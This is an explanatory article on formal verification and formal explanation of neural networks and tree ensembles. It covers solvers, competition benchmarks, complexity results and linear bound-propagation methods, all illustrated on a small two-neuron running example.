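# Formal verification and formal explanation of large machine learning models since 2023

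## What formal verification and formal explanation are

Formal verification of a machine learning model means proving mathematically that the model satisfies a stated property for every input in a specified set. Formal explanation uses the same reasoning to find feature values in an input that guarantee a particular prediction, whatever values the other features take. The usual methods of checking and interpreting models examine a finite number of inputs and generalise from them. Proofs cover all the inputs, but they require a lot of computation. The amount can grow steeply with the size of the model, so much of the research in both fields has tried to make the methods work on larger models.

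### Neural networks and tree ensembles

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The most common such function in the networks that verifiers handle is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and constants are learned from data, so nobody chose them with a rule in mind, and reading them rarely reveals how the network will behave on a new input.

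A decision tree applies a sequence of threshold tests to an input, such as whether the groundwater at a site is deeper than 5 metres. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf that holds a class or a number. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a random portion of the data. Boosted trees are trained one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their scores. XGBoost is a widely used library for building them. Both kinds of model are called tree ensembles. Every tree ensemble divides the input space into finitely many boxes and has a constant output in each.

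One very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The prediction is "low" when y is at most 1 and "high" otherwise. At the sample (−1, 0) both sums equal −1, both neurons output 0, and the prediction is "low". At (1, 0) both neurons output 1, so y = 2 and the prediction is "high".

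### Properties, queries and counterexamples

A property is a statement about a model's outputs that should hold for every input in a specified set. For a model f, an input set X and a condition P, the property is that f(x) satisfies P for all x in X. A verification query is a request to a program, called a verifier, to check one property. A counterexample is an input in X for which f(x) does not satisfy P. For example, "the example network predicts low for every input in the square" is a property, and (1, 0) is a counterexample to it.

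Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A model is locally robust at a sample if its predicted class stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε of that sample. This distance, called the perturbation radius, usually limits how far any single input value may move. For the earlier sample (−1, 0) with ε = 1, x1 can rise no higher than 0, so y never exceeds 1 and the prediction stays "low". With ε = 1.1, the allowed inputs include (0.1, 1), where y = 1.1 and the prediction flips.

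In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample to the property, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The verifier takes the model's equations, the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property, and checks whether any input satisfies all of them. If one does, the result is "satisfiable" (SAT) and that input is a counterexample. If none does, the result is "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) and the property holds.

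A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. An unsound verifier provides no guarantee. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier may have to answer "unknown". Suppose it has computed only that each neuron in the example outputs at most 2, and therefore that y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y never exceeds 3, even though the true maximum is 2.

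Four kinds of general-purpose solver do much of the work behind such queries:

- A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true.
- An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as "a + b > 3 and a < 0".
- A MaxSAT solver finds an assignment that satisfies as many conditions as possible, or the most heavily weighted ones.
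- A mixed-integer solver minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

Tree ensembles are easy to encode this way, because each split compares one feature with a threshold and the output is a sum of constants. For ReLUs, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use an encoding that writes a neuron's weighted sum as h − n, where neither part may be negative, and adds a switch that is either 0 or 1. If the switch is 1, h must be 0, and if it is 0, n must be 0, so h always equals the ReLU's output. At (−1, 0) the first neuron's sum is −1, so the switch is 1, n = 1 and h = 0. Each ReLU neuron needs its own switch, and k switches have 2^k joint settings, which helps explain why size matters so much.

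### What a proof adds to testing

Testing runs the model on chosen inputs and records the failures. It can find a counterexample, but it cannot show that none exists, because some inputs always remain untried. In the running example with ε = 1.1, the inputs that flip the prediction fill two small corners that together make up less than half a percent of the region. A hundred test points drawn uniformly at random would miss both corners about 63% of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

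Real data make the problem worse, because test points cluster where the training points do. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) examined models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a river bank or other open face. The data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, each with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the open face, slope and strength of shaking. One requirement was that a model should never predict sliding when shaking is weak and the site is more than 2.5 km from an open face. Only four training observations met those conditions, so a model could be wrong about nearly all such inputs with no visible effect on its accuracy. An XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy violated this requirement and the three others that Kumar checked, one of which was that stronger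 shaking should not lower the predicted risk.

Kumar then retrained the model under a constraint that forced its output to rise with shaking. The new model was 69.3% accurate. A second round of verification showed that it met the requirement about shaking but still broke requirements that involve several features at once. The thresholds are engineering judgements fitted to Christchurch, and a counterexample shows only that a bad input exists somewhere in the permitted range, not that such a site is likely to occur.

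### An explanation as a series of queries

Verification as described so far checks whether a prediction stays the same when all the inputs may vary. Formal explanation fixes some of them and lets the rest vary. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation or AXp, is a set of features whose values in the sample guarantee the predicted class, however the other features change.

Ignatiev and colleagues compute a formal explanation with a loop. It starts with every feature fixed at its value in the sample, which trivially guarantees the prediction. It then frees one feature at a time and uses a solver to check whether the prediction still holds for all values of the free features. If it does, the feature stays free. If the solver finds a counterexample, the loop fixes the feature again. A sample with n features requires n verification queries.

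For the sample (−1, 0) in the running example there are two.

1. Free x1 and keep x2 = 0. The property fails, because (1, 0) gives y = 2. So x1 goes back to its fixed value.
2. Free x2 and keep x1 = −1. The two sums become −1 + x2 and −1 − x2, and neither can be positive while x2 lies between −1 and 1. So y stays 0, the property holds, and x2 stays free.

What remains is {x1}. In words: the prediction is "low" because x1 is −1, and x2 has no power to change that.

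This reason is minimal, because no feature can be dropped from it, and also minimum, because no valid set has fewer features. The loop guarantees only minimality, and its answer can depend on the order in which it visits the features. Ignatiev and colleagues give a toy model that takes two integers and outputs class 1 unless both are zero or less. For the sample (3, 2), either value alone guarantees class 1, so the loop frees the feature it visits first and keeps the other as the explanation.

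The toy model also shows why the queries have to build on one another. Either integer can vary alone without changing the class, but if both vary, (0, 0) gives class 2. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking features separately does not justify freeing them together, since two features may be individually irrelevant but jointly critical. It also defines sufficient reasons relative to a chosen set of perturbed inputs, often a small neighbourhood of the sample. A reason that suffices within a small radius may fail over the full range of inputs, so a claim of sufficiency means little unless the set is specified.

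Most explanation tools in everyday use come with no such claim. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME creates many altered versions of the sample, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to those near the original, and fits a linear formula with only a few nonzero coefficients. Features with large coefficients count as important. LIME treats the model as a black box and is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a laptop to explain a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds.

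It can also miss a feature that matters. At the sample (0.2, 0) the example network gives y = 0.4, so the prediction is "low". The network's output is the same for x2 and −x2, so a linear fit to points scattered evenly around the sample gives x2 a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Yet moving x2 to 1 raises y to 1.2 and flips the prediction. The only sufficient reason at this sample contains both features. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear formula where a model bends sharply near the sample, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled points. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the sampling also adds uncertainty to the explanation, which users should not overlook.

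Kumar found a related failure in SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a share of the prediction. On inputs where the earthquake model broke a requirement, SHAP could rank the offending feature last of the four. Unlike a sufficient reason, LIME and SHAP scores indicate roughly how much each feature contributes. That can be useful, but neither method justifies saying that a feature cannot change the prediction.

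### Reluplex, ACAS Xu and the first abductive explanations

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) moved to networks designed for a practical use, in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations can rule out a faulty advisory from a network whose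 inputs vary continuously.

Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs the violations as it searches. It splits a neuron into two cases, positive and negative, only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the others, whereas splitting every neuron would create up to 2^300 subproblems. In a test on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all of them, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general SMT solvers solved more than two.

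Katz and colleagues then proved, for 42 of the networks, that certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead never produce "clear of conflict". A harder property, a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, took about 110 hours in total to prove for 41 networks, and the attempts on four more ran out of time. Another query produced a counterexample after 11 hours. The same networks are now a routine benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per query.

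Formal explanation of neural networks started with smaller networks. Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, on datasets with 9 to 32 features. With a mixed-integer solver, finding a minimal sufficient reason took less than a second on average, and the reason kept about 60% of the features. They also tested networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished two handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. The average time rose to 53 seconds, and the average explanation still contained 64% of the pixels. When the loop started from the top left corner, it freed the upper part of the image and kept the lower part. They call this explanation logically correct but unlikely to satisfy every user. No solver they tried found a minimum explanation for any digit within an hour.

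## What makes a model too large to verify

The number of parameters in a model (the weights and constants set during training) is a poor guide to how hard the model is to verify, although it is the usual measure of size. In 2018, networks with only 15 or 20 hidden neurons could stop solvers from finding a minimum explanation. By 2026, verifiers could prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table shows six benchmarks (sets of related queries) from the 2026 competition, for which Ladner and colleagues report the results of 13 tools. The last column is for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

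| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | all inputs, over bands of the state space | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | all inputs, over wide ranges | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | all inputs, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | all inputs, over small ranges | 20 of 21 |
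| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | both inputs, from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from a single pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because the transformer benchmark excludes queries that a simple method could already prove. Still, difficulty clearly does not follow the parameter counts in the second column. VGG-16 has over ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved every property in the set. The drone controller is tiny, yet only two tools proved any of its 68 true properties, and PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none.

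VGG-16 is manageable partly because some queries change very little of its input. Its first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can alter at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million outputs. The verifier can treat the rest as constants. The change spreads in later layers, where the difficulty depends on how many ReLU inputs can change sign.

### Unstable neurons and the perturbation radius

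A ReLU neuron is unstable on an input set if its weighted sum is positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. If the sum keeps the same sign throughout, the neuron is linear on the set, and a verifier can handle it exactly with very little computation. Only unstable neurons need to be split into two cases, active and inactive, so a network with k unstable neurons has up to 2^k combinations to check, regardless of its total number of neurons.

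The running example has two neurons, with sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Neither sum can exceed 2ε − 1 within radius ε of the sample (−1, 0). Both neurons therefore stay at 0 up to ε = 0.5, so the output is constant and the proof takes one line. Beyond 0.5, both neurons are unstable, and verifying the same network can require considering up to four cases.

It is even possible to make a network harder to verify without changing its output on any input. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. One identity that has this effect is

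ReLU(z) = ReLU(t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)).

It holds for every z. If z ranges from 0.2 to 1.4, the original neuron is stable, but both inner neurons are unstable when t = 1. The competition included 120 queries on original and altered networks, and allowed three times as long for the altered ones. The two best tools proved all 96 true properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that propagates bounds and never splits cases, proved 28.

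For a given network and sample, a larger radius can only add unstable neurons. The radius is a less reliable guide when comparing networks, because training matters too. In tests for another competition benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for a network trained to be robust at radius 2/255, but on only 1.3% for a network of the same design trained for 8/255. Widening the networks raised the first figure to 14.3% and did not change the second.

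### Depth and the kind of nonlinearity

Deeper networks are harder to verify because bounding errors compound. The bound of 4 in the running example was too loose because it was calculated as if the two neurons were independent, although they cannot both reach 2 at once. In a deeper network, the next layer's bounds are calculated from ranges that are already too wide, and the same mistake widens them further. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect on three digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons by substituting these simple interval bounds for tighter ones in parts of each network. With two layers, the substitution left the final lower bound unchanged to seven decimal places. With four layers it changed the bound by 5.6, and with six by 792. The bounds remained correct, but bounds that loose can rarely prove a property.

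The difficulty of verification also depends on the type of nonlinear function. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so once a verifier has chosen a piece for every unstable neuron, a standard solver can solve the linear problem that remains. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no straight pieces, so a finite number of linear cases can only approximate it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that verification with such functions is at least as hard as with ReLUs, and that its precise complexity is an open question. Transformers add another difficulty because they multiply varying quantities by each other.

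This helps explain the low figure for the vision transformers, which have only two or three layers. One tool, ACT, did report proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's proposers filtered out the queries with known counterexamples. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or came without a valid counterexample.

### Trees

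A single decision tree is easy to verify, however deep it is, because the verifier only has to check each leaf that the input set can reach. An ensemble is harder because T trees with L leaves each have up to L^T combinations of leaves. Each extra level of depth can double L, so a hundred trees of depth 6 have up to 64^100 combinations, or about 10^180.

Most of those combinations are impossible because the trees test the same features. Suppose one tree adds 1 to the score when the slope is below 3, and another adds 1 when the slope is above 5. No site can meet both conditions, so the score never exceeds 1. If the second tree tested a different feature, the maximum would be 2, and the verifier could find it by maximising each tree separately. That method doesn't work when trees share features, and verifying ensembles is NP-hard in general.

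As with networks, the problem is easier when there are few input features or the radius is small. Four features with 100 thresholds each divide the input space into at most 101^4 boxes, about 104 million, which a computer can check one by one. If the radius is small, most thresholds lie outside the permitted range, and the splits at those thresholds can go only one way.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

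The claim that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete rests on translating a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether all the clauses in a list can be true at once, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". This seems to be hard. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for 3-SAT would provide a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

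Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns such formulas into verification queries with known answers. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The following construction fits those numbers. Take the formula

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r).

1. Each clause gets one neuron, which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For the first clause this is ReLU(1 − p − q − r). In the second, "not p" has the value 1 − p, so the neuron simplifies to ReLU(p + q − r − 1).
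2. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons. When all inputs are 0 or 1, y1 equals 1 if the formula is true and is at most 0 otherwise.
3. Each variable gets two neurons, combined as ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1). The result is 0 at p = 0 and at p = 1, and positive everywhere in between. The second output, y2, adds these up over the variables, so it is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

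The property to verify is that no input gives both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The input (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample because both clause neurons output 0, so y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. This input is also a solution of the formula, with p true and the other variables false. When a formula has no solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

The third step uses the bends in the ReLUs to force every input to be true or false. Without it, a verifier could set every input to ½. Every literal would then be worth ½, every clause neuron would receive 1 − 3/2 and output 0, and y1 would equal 1 for any formula, solvable or not.

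Converting a 3-SAT formula into such a network takes very little time, so a verifier that was fast on all these networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. Finding a counterexample is therefore NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues established with Reluplex, and proving that none exists is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and co-authors, 2024) proves that verification stays coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. This holds on any input set that contains an open region, however small, so shrinking the neighbourhood does not help in the worst case.

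These results concern worst-case networks. Trained networks and random formulas can be much easier. The benchmark contains 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, and therefore up to 2^100 assignments, and four tools settled all of them within time limits averaging about 100 seconds. Proofs were harder to get than counterexamples. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 solvable formulas but could not prove any of the 50 unsolvable ones unsolvable.

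### Networks with few inputs

A verifier can avoid checking 2^k cases when the network has few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line when there are two inputs. With n neurons and d inputs, these boundaries divide the input space into roughly n^d regions at most, and the network is linear in each. A verifier can list the regions and solve one linear problem per region. For 300 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 45,151 regions. For five inputs, there are up to 20 billion, still far fewer than 2^300, which is about 10^90. The method is infeasible for an image with 3,072 inputs.

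Practical tools use less crude methods, but they benefit in the same way. The lattice networks in the table have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Four sound verifiers settled every query about them.

A much better method would have a running time such as 2^d × n², where the exponent of n stays fixed as the number of inputs, d, grows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), also by Froese, Grillo and co-authors, makes such a method look unlikely. It shows that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d. This means that a method of this kind would yield similar ones for a whole class of problems that have resisted them for decades, such as finding k people in a group of n who all know each other. The paper also concludes that listing the regions has essentially the best possible dependence on d. Avoiding this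 limit would require networks with few regions, or networks designed or trained to be easy to verify.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

That conclusion about listing regions relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is now known to be false. ETH stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, stated that for long enough clauses nothing does substantially better than trying all 2^n assignments. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time for clauses of any fixed length is, apart from a polynomial factor,

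2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model independently found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

Lower bounds that assumed ETH or SETH have lost their support. For verification, these include the claim that no method can improve substantially on n^d, so a running time such as n^√d is no longer ruled out. They also include the claim that some networks take time exponential in their number of neurons to verify, which followed from ETH through encodings like the one above. Neither claim has been disproved.

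The NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results still hold because they never depended on ETH. They rule out a polynomial-time verifier unless P = NP, which is still an open question. The W[1]-hardness results also hold, as theorems about the relative difficulty of problems. ETH implied that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm with a running time like 2^d × n². Its refutation removes one reason to believe this but does not contradict it.

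None of this makes verifiers faster. Using a 3-SAT algorithm in a verifier would require translating networks into formulas, the reverse of the encoding above. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes over a thousand logic gates, each with its own variable, so even an ACAS Xu network would become a formula with millions of variables. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables can easily be slower than trying all 2^300 settings of the network's 300 neurons.

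The new algorithm also doesn't help at realistic sizes. For a million variables, the factor log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, before counting the hidden constant. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Practical SAT solvers rely on conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end so that the search doesn't repeat it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning.

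### From small models to large ones

Verifiers use different methods for larger networks. For a small network, a solver can work with the exact equations, which include an on/off choice for each ReLU, and search until it has an answer. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver in this way, but only on smaller networks. On larger ones, it replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines that enclose it, computes bounds from those lines, and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The relaxed problem takes much less computation, but if time runs out before the bounds are tight enough, the verifier returns "unknown".

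Relaxation also suits different hardware from exact solving. An exact solver makes long chains of dependent decisions, which suits a CPU. Propagating bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once if they fit in its memory. The competition lets each team choose between machines that cost the same to rent. In 2025, four of the seven tools ran on machines with a GPU (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, ten of thirteen did, and PyRAT was among those that had switched.

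The biggest change is in how much of the input space a proof covers. When a controller has two to six inputs, a query can cover every state it might encounter, and several benchmarks do this. An ACAS Xu proof, for example, applies to every encounter of a given kind. Queries about image classifiers cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen images. In the transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 input values may move by 1/255 in either direction, so a proof applies to one photograph and its near-copies, which make up less than one part in 10^6,000 of all possible inputs.

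## Bounding a network's outputs with linear relaxation

To prove that the running example's output y never exceeds 3, a verifier can use any upper bound on y that is at most 3, even if it is larger than the exact maximum. Bound propagation computes upper bounds by passing limits through the network's layers. When both inputs are between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 2. The simplest method gives a bound of 4, and the standard ones give 3.

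Verifiers usually rewrite a property so that it holds when some function f of the input is never negative. For a classifier, f is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, with one such function per rival. A lower bound of 0 or more on f proves the property.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose the inputs x to a linear layer z = Wx + b lie between l and u. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries replaced by 0, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries replaced by 0. Then

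lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A negative weight swaps the limits because a higher input then produces a lower output. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, so applying the ReLU to both limits gives the limits of its output. In the example, both sums range from −2 to 2, both ReLUs from 0 to 2, and y from 0 to 4.

The bound of 4 is loose because the two sums cannot both equal 2, and intervals don't include information about which inputs produce each extreme. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show that interval arithmetic loses precision this way even without a ReLU. Adding the two sums gives 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4.

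### Two lines around each ReLU

CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds each neuron by linear formulas in the inputs instead of by fixed numbers. Linear layers cause no loss, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is itself linear. An unstable ReLU has a bend, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then for any α from 0 to 1

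αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Stable neurons need no relaxation. For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1.

The same approach works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, with tangents and chords as the enclosing lines. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it took about 20% longer for these functions than for ReLUs.

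### The backward pass

The backward pass computes a single linear function of the inputs that lies above the network's output, or below it, everywhere in the input set. It starts at the output and works towards the inputs. For an upper bound on the example:

1. Write the output in terms of the two ReLU outputs: y = h1 + h2.
2. Replace each ReLU output by a line. For an upper bound, a positive coefficient calls for the upper line and a negative one for the lower line. Both coefficients are 1, so y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1).
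3. Substitute the sums z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The x2 terms cancel, which leaves y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Find the largest value of this function on the input set. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

Intervals miss the cancellation in step 3. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for every layer. The last step never needs a solver. If the function is a·x + c and each input may move by ε from a sample x0, the maximum is

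a·x0 + c + ε(|a1| + |a2| + …),

and the minimum has a minus sign before ε.

Step 2 uses the limits l and u of every neuron, so the verifier first runs a backward pass for the neurons of each earlier layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

### What α-CROWN optimises

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but some are much tighter than others. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, this sets α to 1 for both neurons, so the lower bound on y is the minimum of z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is −2. Setting both slopes to 0 gives the true minimum, 0. In general, slopes α1 and α2 give a bound of −2·max(α1, α2).

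α-CROWN searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, compute

max over α of ( min over x in X of L(x, α) ),

where L is the linear function from the backward pass and α stands for the slopes of all unstable neurons. The method improves the slopes by gradient steps, as in training, and keeps each one between 0 and 1. It can stop at any time, because the bound is sound at every step. These slopes are the α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

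An alternative is linear programming, which uses both extreme lower lines (α = 0 and α = 1) at once and finds the best bound they allow. Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN's bounding step can be one or two orders of magnitude faster. α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound, because its limits l and u on the hidden neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers and improve along with the output bound. A linear program has to keep those limits fixed, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

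Adjusting the slopes does not improve the upper bound of 3 in the example, because that bound uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers pass a set of possible values forward through the network instead. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share a coefficient, so the set retains some of the dependence that intervals lose. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another. At an unstable ReLU, the lower line must be parallel to the upper one, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, explain, and a new coefficient covers the gap between the lines. In the example the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so

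y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2,

with e1 and e2 between −1 and 1. This gives a range from −1 to 3.

A star set also allows linear constraints on the coefficients. It can therefore use both extreme lower lines at once, which gives 0 to 3 in the example, or represent one side of a ReLU's bend exactly. Finding its limits takes more computation because it generally requires linear programming. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the verifier nnenum switches between coarse zonotopes and more accurate star sets, depending on how complex the current subproblem is.

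### The convex relaxation barrier

All the linear methods so far give an upper bound of 3 because they enclose each ReLU separately, as a function of its own sum, in a convex region. A convex region contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The graph of the ReLU runs from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so any convex region around it also contains (1, 1.5), which lies on the segment between those ends. At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1, so any such relaxation must allow both neurons to output 1.5. That makes y = 3, although the true output is 2.

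The smallest convex region around the ReLU is the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, including CROWN, cannot produce tighter bounds than the triangle allows. They call this the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to α-CROWN, which can produce tighter bounds than a linear program that starts from loose limits on the hidden neurons, but not tighter than one that starts from the best limits the triangle can provide.

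To test whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed those best possible triangle bounds by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for an ordinarily trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second column gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after an attack. The other columns give the share that each method failed to prove robust.

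| Radius ε | Misclassified | Mixed-integer solver | Best triangle bounds | One fast pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

At radius 0.02, the best triangle bounds left almost twice as many images unproved as the mixed-integer solver, which had a limit of an hour. The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size trained with a relaxation in mind. At radius 0.1, the best triangle bounds left 17.2% of images unproved, compared with an exact figure of 14.5%.

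### Getting from 3 to 2

A relaxation that encloses both neurons together reaches the true maximum. As the inputs range over the square, the pair (z1, z2) ranges over a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners h1 + h2 equals 2, 2, 0 and 0, which is also the value of 1 + (z1 + z2)/2. A sum of ReLUs is convex, so it cannot rise above that plane between the corners. Hence

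h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2.

The separate upper lines gave 2 + x1, which is looser by 1 everywhere.

The improvement depends on the verifier using the diamond. If it has only the bounds −2 and 2 on each sum, it cannot exclude the pair (2, 2). Salman and colleagues prove that when separate bounds like these, which form a box, are the only constraints on the sums, enclosing the neurons jointly is no tighter than enclosing them separately.

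Another way past the barrier is to relax one ReLU at a time, but as a function of all its inputs instead of only their sum. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, and their fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier. This relaxation is also exact on the running example. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. The bounds add up to 2.

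| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| CROWN, both slopes 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| α-CROWN, or star set with triangles | 0 | 3 |
| Both neurons together | 0 | 2 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

CROWN's lower bound is worse than the interval bound here. A verifier can compute both and keep the better one, since both are sound.

### What each relaxation can express

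Different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions made of finitely many linear pieces have at least one ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every box of inputs. With a single input, intervals suffice for every such function that only rises or only falls, but not for some convex ones, such as |x|. CROWN's lines and the triangle also suffice for all the convex ones, and joint relaxations suffice for every single-input function of this kind.

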